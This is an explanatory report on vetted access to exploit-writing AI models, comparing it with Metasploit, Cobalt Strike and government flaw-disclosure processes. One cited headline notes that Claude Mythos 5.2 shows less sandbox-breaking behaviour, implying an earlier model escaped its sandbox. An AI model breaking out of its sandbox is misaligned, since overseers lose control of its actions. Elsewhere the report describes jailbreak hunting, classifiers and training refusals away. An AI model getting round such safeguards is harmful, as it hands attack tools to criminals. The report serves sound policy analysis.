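# Access to AI systems that find and exploit software flaws: security, vetting and release

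## What are exploit-finding AI systems, and why restrict who can use them?

Exploit-finding models are AI models that can find flaws in software and build working attacks from them. They are large language models, the same technology used to answer questions and write code. They usually work as agents, which means that someone points the model at a program and it reads the code, runs experiments and reports what it finds. By late 2026 the best known were Anthropic's Claude Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Neither AI company offers these models to the general public. Organisations apply for access, and the company decides whom to approve.

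Looking for a flaw to fix it and looking for one to break in are mostly the same work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's ordinary models block most security work while vetted users meet fewer blocks. Such blocking also hinders defenders, many of whom were running into high refusal rates across the leading models by the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

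### One flaw, from discovery to patch

FreeBSD is a free operating system that runs on many servers. For 17 years, its code for sharing files over a network contained a mistake, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes. When a computer connected, the server copied part of the incoming message into a 96-byte space in memory, but the only length check allowed up to 400 bytes. A sender could therefore write as many as 304 bytes into the adjacent memory, where the machine keeps track of which instructions to run next.

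The mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should not allow. It does nothing until someone uses it, and the code or sequence of steps that does so is an *exploit*. Here the exploit is six messages. The first five place data in memory piece by piece. The sixth makes the server run fragments of its own code in a new order. This adds the attacker's key to the list of keys that open the administrator's account, which gives the attacker control of the machine.

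Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, found this flaw and wrote the exploit within several hours, with no human help after the initial request. At the time, the flaw was a *zero-day*, meaning FreeBSD's developers did not know about it, so no fix existed.

A working exploit helps a defender tell whether a bug is dangerous, which can be hard to judge from the code alone. Compilers normally place a guard value in memory that exposes this kind of overflow before it does harm, and the Anthropic researchers admit that they might have dismissed the bug as harmless if they had only read the code. But the compiler setting FreeBSD used protects only functions that handle arrays of characters, and this one stored integers. Trying the attack showed that the bug could be exploited. For the same reason, organisations authorise a group of people, called a *red team*, to attack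 their own systems in order to test them.

The next step is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic's outer limit is 90 days plus another 45. The FreeBSD flaw received a public catalogue number, CVE-2026-4747, and a patch, but a patch protects only the machines that install it. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an N-day. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call the time between a patch's release and its installation the "patch gap" and point out that the patch itself helps attackers find the bug.

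### How large a jump was Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not train to hack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the scheme giving selected organisations access, attributes the model's security skill to its strength in coding and reasoning. A developer may therefore end up with a hacking tool unintentionally, by improving a model's programming ability.

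To test the model, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain bugs. A final copy reviewed the reports and discarded the trivial ones.

The model's findings included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The flaw arose from two separate mistakes in combination. The thousand runs that found it cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, on a line of code that automated testing tools had executed five million times. On Linux, it chained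 together two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

Some of these findings were less alarming than others. The researchers thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit, and several thousand scans of Linux produced no successful remote attacks, only attacks that require an account on the machine. Still, Mythos Preview was far better than Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, at exploiting flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

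Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so it could show outsiders very little. Two outside assessments help in judging its claims. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence in June 2026 and divided the question into two parts.

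Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real leap in building exploits. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index, on which Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

It was much less clear whether Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations rose sharply after the release, but so did spending on the search, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Older models might have found many of the same bugs on the same budget. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is presumably easier than locating it in a large codebase. In curl,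 a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools, but several AI scanners had already checked curl, which made it close to the hardest test available. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

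In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that their main concern in testing Mythos Preview was its ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploits and join them into complete attacks, and that this was a main motive for the limited release. If Epoch AI is right, defenders without access to Mythos Preview could still have done a lot of bug-hunting with other models. They would mostly have lost the ability to prove which bugs were dangerous, which is also the ability an attacker would most want.

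### Can it, and will it?

Discussions of these models often confuse capability, which is whether a model can build an exploit, with permissiveness, which is whether it will build one when asked. Developers limit permissiveness with *safeguards*. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that screen its inputs and outputs.

OpenAI trained its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, further to make GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was meant to be better at specialised tasks such as finding zero-days and chaining exploits, and to refuse fewer requests. Figures published in August 2026 separate these two effects unusually well. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or gaining administrator rights. Daybreak is OpenAI's access programme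 for defenders. Its Blue tier switches off the outer screening, and its Red tier offers the specially trained models.

| Model and access | What still stands in the way | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | Outer screening and trained refusals | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Trained refusals | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Some trained refusals | 57.3% |
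| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Few trained refusals | 95.0% |

Nearly all of the difference on these requests came from further training rather than from removing the outer screening. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asked for a macOS tool that bypasses password prompts and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, which would be equally useful to a red team and a thief. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it, while the other three set-ups refused.

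The 95.0% and 2.0% scores come from OpenAI's internal measure of compliance, which counts how often a model goes along with a request. A high score does not show that the resulting code works, so the gap should not be read as a difference in skill. The requests also come from the extreme end of security work, so the 2.0% is little guide to Daybreak Blue's value for reviewing code or analysing malware, the kind of work OpenAI recommends it for.

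The two models were much closer on tests of skill, and the cyber model did not always do better. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse than Sol on a test that combined finding vulnerabilities with writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed. It also trailed Sol on ExploitBench, a harder exploit-building test that leaves more of the software's defences on, when attempts were limited to 300 turns. The gap narrowed at 600 turns. OpenAI rated both models High on its Preparedness Framework, the company's scale for dangerous abilities, one level below Critical.

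So a developer can make a cautious model compliant without making it much more capable. Capability can also rise without much change in compliance, and sooner or later both rise together. Days before it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a forthcoming general model. In November it released a security version of that model, GPT-6 Astra, under the name GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical. According to OpenAI figures in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and built working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first release was limited to a small number of approved customers for fear of misuse, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused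 AI model amid growing alarm*.

### One model under two names

In June 2026, Anthropic launched the same underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. When a classifier in Fable detects a request about hacking, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic lifts the security safeguards in Mythos.

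With the fallback to Opus switched off, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, but nobody was trying to evade them in those runs. Participants in an outside bounty programme then spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards in general, and found none. The AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic concedes that preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

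The pair current in late 2026 is Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists these security results, with safeguards off:

| Model | CyScenarioBench | CVE Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 61% | no score |

CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. Each laboratory's scores come from different tasks, so the figure for GPT-6 Cyber is only a rough comparison. CVE Rediscovery covers 1,829 flaws that were already public, and a model may have partly memorized them from its training data.

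The most telling row is Opus 5.5, which anyone can use with its safeguards on. With them off, it outscored Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted organisations. The ability was therefore already in products on general sale, and safeguards kept the public from using it. Anthropic keeps adjusting those safeguards. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer security requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

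These controls depend on where the model runs. With *hosted access*, the model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines, and users send requests to it. The developer can monitor the traffic (Anthropic keeps 30 days of it by default for Mythos models), tighten a classifier, or close an account. A model's *weights* are the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. The classifiers don't come with the copy, and the holder can train the refusals away, much as OpenAI did.

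### Why a model differs from a single exploit

An exploit for the FreeBSD flaw becomes less useful as servers install the patch, but the model that wrote it can still find flaws in other files and operating systems. A patch may even help the model write new exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 as potentially exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each. More than half of the attempts succeeded.

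Defenders can partly address this by running a model over their own code first, which leaves it much less to find there later. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox's maker Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs. In the same statement, which Pogorelec quotes, he said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, so a newer model can apparently still find flaws in code that an earlier one has already searched.

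Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders eventually, as fuzzers did. Fuzzers feed random input to a program until it crashes, and people once feared they would mainly help attackers. But the group also expects a rough transition, in which attackers could gain the advantage if laboratories release models carelessly. This is the case for giving defenders a head start by letting them use the models first. The forecast comes from a company with a product to sell, and the fuzzer comparison may not hold for a tool that also writes exploits. A head start also helps only if defenders use it, so a model that almost nobody can access protects very little software.

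Models trained to attack other AI models raise the same question about release. A developer can use such a model to find and fix weaknesses in a chatbot's safeguards, but anyone else with access could use it to bypass those safeguards.

The developer of an exploit-finding model has to decide how to secure it against theft, who can use it and under what controls, and what to publish, up to and including the weights. The developer can revise the first two decisions as evidence comes in, but cannot recall the weights once they are published.

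## What happened when earlier hacking tools were sold or published?

Before AI models could write exploits, people who built tools for authorised break-ins had to decide who should get them. From 2003, HD Moore and a group of volunteers gave their tool, Metasploit, to anyone who wanted it. Strategic Cyber began selling its tool, Cobalt Strike, in 2012 and checked every buyer first. Criminals and government hackers ended up using both tools.

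### Metasploit, free to anyone

In 2003 Moore worked in penetration testing, in which testers break into a client's network with permission and report how they got in. The team depended on exploits that strangers had posted online. In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) recalls that typical ones were useless for professional work. Often they contained a memory address that was right for only one version of the target, or didn't specify how much space the attack code had to fit into.

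Metasploit builds an attack from two parts. The exploit triggers the bug, and the payload is the code that runs once the attacker is in, such as a program that takes over the victim's screen. A user picks one of each and the software joins them, so a new exploit can use existing payloads. The first version had 11 exploits, and three years later there were 156 exploits and 76 payloads, Moore told Greenemeier (2006) in *Q&A*. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and kept the code open. By about 2012, the installer had roughly 65,000 unique downloads in a typical month, according to TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*.

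Moore told Greenemeier that publishing exploits has practical benefits. A network administrator can use a working exploit to check that a patch closed the hole, instead of trusting the vendor. Companies that make intrusion detection software can use it to write reliable *signatures*, the patterns the software looks for. Penetration testers can also use it to do their jobs.

Moore also had a political motive. Moore said in Assured's *Five Minutes With* (2025) that software vendors were pressing to make publishing exploits a crime, and that only rich companies could afford testing tools. Moore thought vendors would neglect flaws that nobody could demonstrate. For example, Microsoft stopped sending progress reports after Moore published a series of browser bugs in July 2006. It gave an update on the 90 or more bugs still pending only after somebody posted a working exploit for one flaw.

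Metasploit let each exploit's author decide when to release it. Moore usually waited for a patch, but sometimes released earlier if the vendor was slow. In August 2012 Metasploit added an exploit for a flaw in Java, which millions of web browsers used, before Oracle had released a fix. Moore defended this by saying that nearly every recent exploit of this type in Metasploit had first appeared in a real attack.

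Pete Lindstrom, an analyst at Spire Security, told TechTarget that this missed the total effect. An organisation can lower its risk by testing itself with Metasploit, but attackers can use the same exploits before most other organisations have patched. Joshua Corman of the internet company Akamai stated this worry as a law: "Casual attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit."

### Cobalt Strike, sold to approved buyers

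Cobalt Strike is used mostly after a break-in. It places a program called Beacon on the victim's computer, and Beacon receives commands from a server that the operator controls. The operator can use Beacon to study the machine, load more software and copy data. Red teams use Cobalt Strike to imitate a skilled intruder so that a client's security staff can practise catching one.

Fortra, which now owns Cobalt Strike, screens every order and trial request for signs of deception, checks foreign customers against US sanctions lists, and judges whether the applicant has a plausible use for the product. Only approved applicants can download it. The trial version is deliberately worse at evading defences. The full version writes a customer number into the files it generates. Cobalt Strike's *License Authorization Files* says this number is in the last four bytes of the small program that first runs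 on the target machine. An investigator who recovers that program can therefore connect it to a licence.

Raphael Mudge, who ran the product at Strategic Cyber, described one case in which the checks worked. The company received a trial request from a detective in a small-town police department, sent from a genuine government address. The identity and location raised no concern, but the company refused because it could not see why the department would need such a tool. It then received a strangely worded follow-up email under the name "Minolta Copier". The address matched a model of office printer, and the company concluded that somebody had broken into the department's network and was applying from there. An intruder applying from a security consultancy would have had a much more plausible reason to request the tool.

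The vetting did not stop people from making unauthorised copies. According to Recorded Future's *Identifying Cobalt Strike Servers*, people removed the restrictions from the downloadable trial, and unauthorised copies began to appear on dark web markets. The UK's National Crime Agency dates the spread of pirated versions to the mid-2010s. Legal copies came with free training guides and videos, so a criminal who adopted the tool needed little skill or money.

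Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware families that used cracked copies of the security tool Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and in hospitals it delayed test results and chemotherapy. Microsoft also observed groups acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies. According to a separate Microsoft page, hackers tried to infect roughly 1.5 million devices with cracked copies in two years.

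On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York granted an order against the servers behind these copies to Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share security information. The case rested partly on copyright, because the criminals had altered and reused Microsoft's and Fortra's code. The order let the three organisations notify internet providers and national response teams, who helped take the servers offline and so cut Beacon off from its operators. Microsoft expected the criminals to try again and planned to keep acting against them.

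Police forces joined in with Operation Morpheus, which took more than two and a half years to prepare. In one week of June 2024, the National Crime Agency and its partners in other countries targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 were down by the end of the week.

In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Its *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* adds that the partners had seized over 200 domains, and that the average time from finding a malicious server to closing it was under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

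If the 80% figure is right, enforcement against a leaked tool can work, though in this case it came roughly a decade after the product went on sale. But Fortra was reporting on its own campaign, and fewer copies of Cobalt Strike may not mean fewer attacks. Recorded Future's *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020* (2021) had already predicted that more attackers would take up free alternatives such as Sliver and Mythic.

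The same analysts provide a rough comparison of the two release policies. In 2020 they found more than 10,000 servers controlling malicious software or hacking tools. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* gives their counts as 1,441 for Cobalt Strike, whose buyers were vetted, and 1,122 for Metasploit, which is free, together a quarter of the total. Authorised red teams ran some of those servers, and the two tools do somewhat different jobs, so the difference between the counts means little. Still, other researchers had found that most Cobalt Strike deployments whose payload they could examine used cracked or trial versions. Vetting did not keep criminal use small, though it may have delayed it.

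### Does publishing an exploit speed up attacks or patches?

The largest study against early publication is Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021). Kenna, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, paid the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to analyse data from nearly 500 organisations and 13 million of their machines. The security company Fortinet contributed records of attacks. Among almost 60,000 flaws published since 2017, the analysts compared those where exploit code came out before the patch with those where it came out afterwards.

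When the exploit came out before the patch, attacks happened an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. This gap grows with the length of the observation period, so the exact number matters less than the direction. Organisations did not patch any faster in response, and took 63 days on average, compared with 53 otherwise. Among flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity, spread over six times as many organisations.

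Cyentia also tested a more charitable explanation, that attacks were already happening and the published code only helped detection software notice them sooner. If so, detections should jump on the day a new signature goes live. Somebody detected an attack on that day for 17% of the flaws, but those detections made up less than 0.2% of all recorded activity. Signatures also tended to arrive later when the exploit came before the patch.

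Cyentia tested only two other explanations for the earlier attacks, faster patching and faster detection, so Kenna's claim to have ruled out every other explanation is too strong. Exploit writers and criminals both prefer flaws that are easy to attack in software that many organisations run. Some public exploits also copy attacks already under way, as Moore said of Metasploit's, and in those cases the attack caused the publication. The factor of 15 probably combines the effects of publishing and of picking good targets, and the study does not separate them.

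Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, reached a more balanced result. They studied the disclosure of flaws in general, not exploit code specifically, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. They compared flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately. Immediate announcement brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets, but the attacks also ended sooner, so the total number was about the same.

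In an article for the LSE Business Review, the two suggest that the early end came because defenders reacted faster and attackers moved on once their attacks stopped working. They decline to conclude that private reporting is the better policy, but one of their findings counts against sudden publication now. The effect was stronger in periods with many new flaws, when security staff had to spread their attention, and AI is making such periods common. By June 2026, the large American firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview were disclosing more than four times as many flaws a month as in 2025, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026).

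Publication does seem to make vendors release patches sooner, as Moore believed. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated that disclosing a flaw makes its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is compatible with Kenna's figures, which measure how quickly customers install a patch. A vendor under pressure may write the fix sooner, but the patch gap, when a public exploit is most dangerous, can stay just as long.

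Mosk's results suggest that a lot of information about flaws can be published without helping attackers. Disclosures by the firms with Mythos Preview more than doubled relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, so the share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Most of the fall came from flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the vendor announced them. However, an attacker who reads an announcement of this kind still has to write the exploit.

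### The argument over free tools

People who defend publishing attack tools say that serious attackers already have their own. The researcher David Litchfield told TechTarget that without Metasploit "the bad guys would be writing their own tools anyway" and defenders would have none. Critics answer that a free tool saves criminals work they would otherwise have to pay for or do badly. Litvak (2020) set out both positions in *Advanced Pasta Threat* and found very little evidence for either.

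*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises several earlier measurements, some of which support Litchfield. Capable attackers clearly do not wait for Metasploit. Charrier and Weiner followed 138 exploited flaws that were disclosed in 2023, and 97 of these were zero-days. Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. In Kenna's data, about two thirds of the flaws under attack had no known public exploit.

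But Bilge and Dumitras also saw the volume of attacks rise by as much as 100,000 times once the flaws were public. A few attackers can make their own exploits, and many more will use one that already exists. Recorded Future's analysts found that even skilled state hacking groups used public tools to cut costs, and that over 40% of the servers the analysts detected in 2020 ran open-source software. So the critics were right about how many attacks there would be, although Litchfield was right about whether they would happen at all.

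In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm hit 75,000 systems. Its attack was based largely on code that Litchfield had presented at a conference, for a flaw that already had a patch. Litchfield continued to defend research and testing tools, but said the worm had ended the idea that such work was purely intellectual.

Defenders of publication also say that nobody can detect a tool without a sample of it. Litvak's own work supports them. Litvak compiled dozens of open-source attack libraries in many ways, recorded the patterns this left in the finished programs, and searched a malware database for matches. *The OST map* reports that signatures made from these patterns exposed real attack campaigns that had gone undetected. Recorded Future could likewise find Cobalt Strike servers by the security certificate that came with the product, because many operators never replaced it. It identified servers an average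 of 61 days before they appeared in public sources.

Some of this benefit is circular, since knowing a free tool's patterns mainly helps to catch people who use that tool. Detection companies also need only a sample of the tool, which doesn't have to be public. Kenna found that signatures came faster after an orderly patch, which suggests that sharing samples privately works at least as well as publishing them.

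None of these studies measures how many break-ins were prevented because a tester with Metasploit found the hole first. Marcus Ranum, then head of security at Tenable, had once been sure that Metasploit increased risk but became unsure, because such tools might force system owners to harden their machines. There is fairly good evidence for holding back an exploit until a patch exists, and preferably until customers have installed it. It is still unclear whether a free testing tool does more harm than good over twenty years.

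### From tools to models

The makers of Cobalt Strike vetted buyers before giving them a copy of the software, and copies later had to be tracked down across 27 countries. If an AI system is hosted, users don't receive a copy, so the provider can cut off a user by closing their account.

The British firm MDSec had already moved partway towards hosted access with its rival to Cobalt Strike. MDSec's *Nighthawk* explains that the firm had seen criminals crack trial versions, so it lets prospective customers try Nighthawk only in a laboratory on its own machines. It sells at least three licences at a time, which keeps out individuals, and marks each customer's build so that it can trace a leak. The firm had seen no abuse when it wrote this, but it concedes that any licensing system can be cracked. Paying customers also still receive the software, whereas users of a hosted AI model do not.

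Hosting a model does not control where its output goes. MDSec published its account after another security company, Proofpoint, had spotted Nighthawk during a legitimate customer's exercise, analysed it and published several of its unpublicised methods of evading detection. An exploit that a vetted tester obtains from a model can be detected, analysed and published in the same way. As in the police printer case, an attacker can also get past account checks by applying or logging in as somebody respectable.

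Critics of Metasploit worried that it would save attackers labour, and labour is also what a model saves most. Householder and colleagues (also covered in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*) looked at 75,807 catalogued flaws and found public exploit code for only 3,164, about 4%. Many of the rest were presumably not worth the time it would take to write an exploit. A model that can write exploits by the hundred makes far more flaws worth trying, for both testers and criminals.

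Detection also gets harder. Investigators could recognise Cobalt Strike by its default certificate, its customer number or its reused code, because every copy was nearly the same program. A model can write different code each time, so Litvak's search for shared patterns would find much less. When the developer hosts the model, its logs can replace the customer number and may reveal more, since they record what the user was trying to do. A stolen or published copy of the weights leaves no such logs. It would also be harder to find than a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, which has to run a server that victims' machines can reach over the internet. Anyone with the right hardware can run a model offline.

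## What can be learned from how governments decide whether to disclose software flaws?

An intelligence agency that discovers a zero-day can tell the software's maker, who can then fix it for everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break into a target's machines. Keeping quiet leaves its own country's hospitals and banks exposed, since they usually run the same software. Some governments make this choice through an *equities process*, named after the official word for the interests that different departments have in the outcome, such as spying or protecting the power grid. AI companies now privately make similar choices about the flaws their models find.

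### The American process

Since about 2010, the United States has used an equities process to decide whether to disclose software flaws, but most of the details were secret until the White House released the charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). By then EternalBlue, an exploit that had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), had shown how much harm withholding a flaw can cause. The charter covers flaws that are new and not publicly known. Disclosure is the default unless the government has "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

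An agency that finds such a flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose or withhold it. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with a stake then has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, experts from each side have seven business days to reach agreement. If they cannot, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly.

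Ten bodies sit on the board: the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The NSA attends as part of the Department of Defense. Agencies that break into foreign networks therefore have to argue with departments that look after banks, power companies and American software exports. The board has no members from outside the government.

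The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these defensive concerns against the flaw's value for intelligence, police or military work, and asks whether the agency could get the same result another way. It also considers how companies and foreign governments would react if they learned that the United States had known about the flaw.

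If the board's members cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that disagrees with the result can appeal through the committees of the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency should tell the vendor within seven business days where possible. The board must review withheld flaws every year. It can also choose something in between, such as telling people how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, or limiting how agencies use it.

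The biggest gap concerns flaws that the government buys or receives from foreign partners, because a non-disclosure agreement with the seller or partner can prevent disclosure even if the board favors it. In 2016, before the charter came out, for example, the FBI paid a contractor for a way into an iPhone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. Other exceptions matter less, such as the one for flaws that researchers already intend to disclose quickly.

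Congress made annual reports mandatory in 2019. The classified version must show how many flaws agencies submitted, how many they excluded from review and how many they disclosed, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The public appendix only has to include the number of flaws the government disclosed and the number of those it knows vendors have patched, according to the copy of the law on congress.wiki.

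ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the US government disclosed 39 software flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. About a quarter of the disclosures therefore came from a second look, which is decent evidence that periodic review has some effect. ODNI could not give the total number of flaws submitted for review because the intelligence agencies do not collect it, so outsiders cannot work out what share the government keeps secret. The NSA claimed in 2015 to have disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but it did not say how many flaws that was or whether it had used them first.

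### Britain and China

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published an outline of its process in November 2018. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies examines each flaw, starting from the assumption that disclosure is in the national interest. If the panel sees a case for keeping the flaw secret, an Equity Board considers it, and the hardest cases go to a committee led by the chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre. The final decision therefore rests with an official whose job is defence, though the centre is part of GCHQ. These bodies consider whether a fix is possible, how much the agencies need the flaw and how much danger it poses to British users, and they review each decision to withhold at least once a year. Some flaws are exempt from the process, including those in software that its maker no longer supports and those that an allied country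 has already assessed.

China's 2021 rule gives the state early knowledge of flaws that other people have found. A company must report a flaw in its network product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Researchers generally may not publish details before a fix, and may not send unpublished details abroad except to the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, after an engineer there reported a severe flaw in the logging program Log4j to its maintainers abroad and the company did not promptly tell the ministry.

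In *Sleight of Hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced how these reports can pass from the ministry to organisations that work with China's intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might help explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. The timing fits, but those hackers were improving anyway. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is much narrower. From 11 September 2026, it requires manufacturers to report only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with deadlines of 24 and 72 hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. A government that receives only those reports learns much less that it could use for its own hacking.

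### How often does somebody else find the same flaw?

The case for withholding a flaw depends heavily on *rediscovery*, the chance that somebody else finds it independently. Telling the vendor about a flaw nobody else would ever find protects almost nobody and loses the agency a way to break into systems, but if others are likely to find the flaw soon, withholding it leaves the public exposed to them. Two studies from 2017 estimated very different rediscovery rates.

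*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examines about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group of exploit developers collected between 2002 and 2016. Such collections are rarely shared. In a typical year, people outside the group found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in the stock, and in 90 days less than 1%. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public.

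In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used developers' bug records to count how often separate people had reported the same flaw. Their data covered more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws have at least two independent finders within a year. In Android, 13.9% had a second finder within 60 days and 20% within 90 days, but only slightly more than 21% within 120 days.

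The two studies measured different things. The exploits in the RAND study came from one skilled group that had chosen flaws worth keeping, and the RAND team could see a rediscovery only if somebody made it public. A flaw that a foreign agency also found and kept secret still counted as not rediscovered. Herr and colleagues studied popular programs that many people were searching for flaws at once, often with the same tools and for the same cash rewards, which raises the rediscovery rate. But developers were fixing those flaws, which left less time for anyone to find them again. The true rate for a government's stock could well lie between the two estimates, though neither study can establish that.

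Suppose an agency withholds 1,000 flaws. The table shows how many of them others would find, first at the published rates and then if AI made rediscovery five times as fast. Nobody has measured the real increase, so the factor of five is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that each flaw faces the same risk of being rediscovered every day.

| Rate before AI | Found within a year | Within a year, five times as fast | Within 90 days, five times as fast | Within 30 days, five times as fast |
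|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND) | 57 | 254 | 70 | 24 |
| 15% a year (Herr and colleagues, low) | 150 | 556 | 182 | 65 |
| 20% a year (Herr and colleagues, high) | 200 | 672 | 241 | 88 |

If rediscovery were five times faster, even the RAND rate would exceed the highest rate that Herr and colleagues estimated for ordinary software. An annual review would come too late for between a quarter and two thirds of the stockpiled flaws. The Android figures suggest that real rediscoveries come early, because easy flaws are found first, so the last two columns are probably too low. But the figures measure rediscoveries rather than attacks. Many of the new finders would be defenders, and a defender who reports a flaw gets it fixed.

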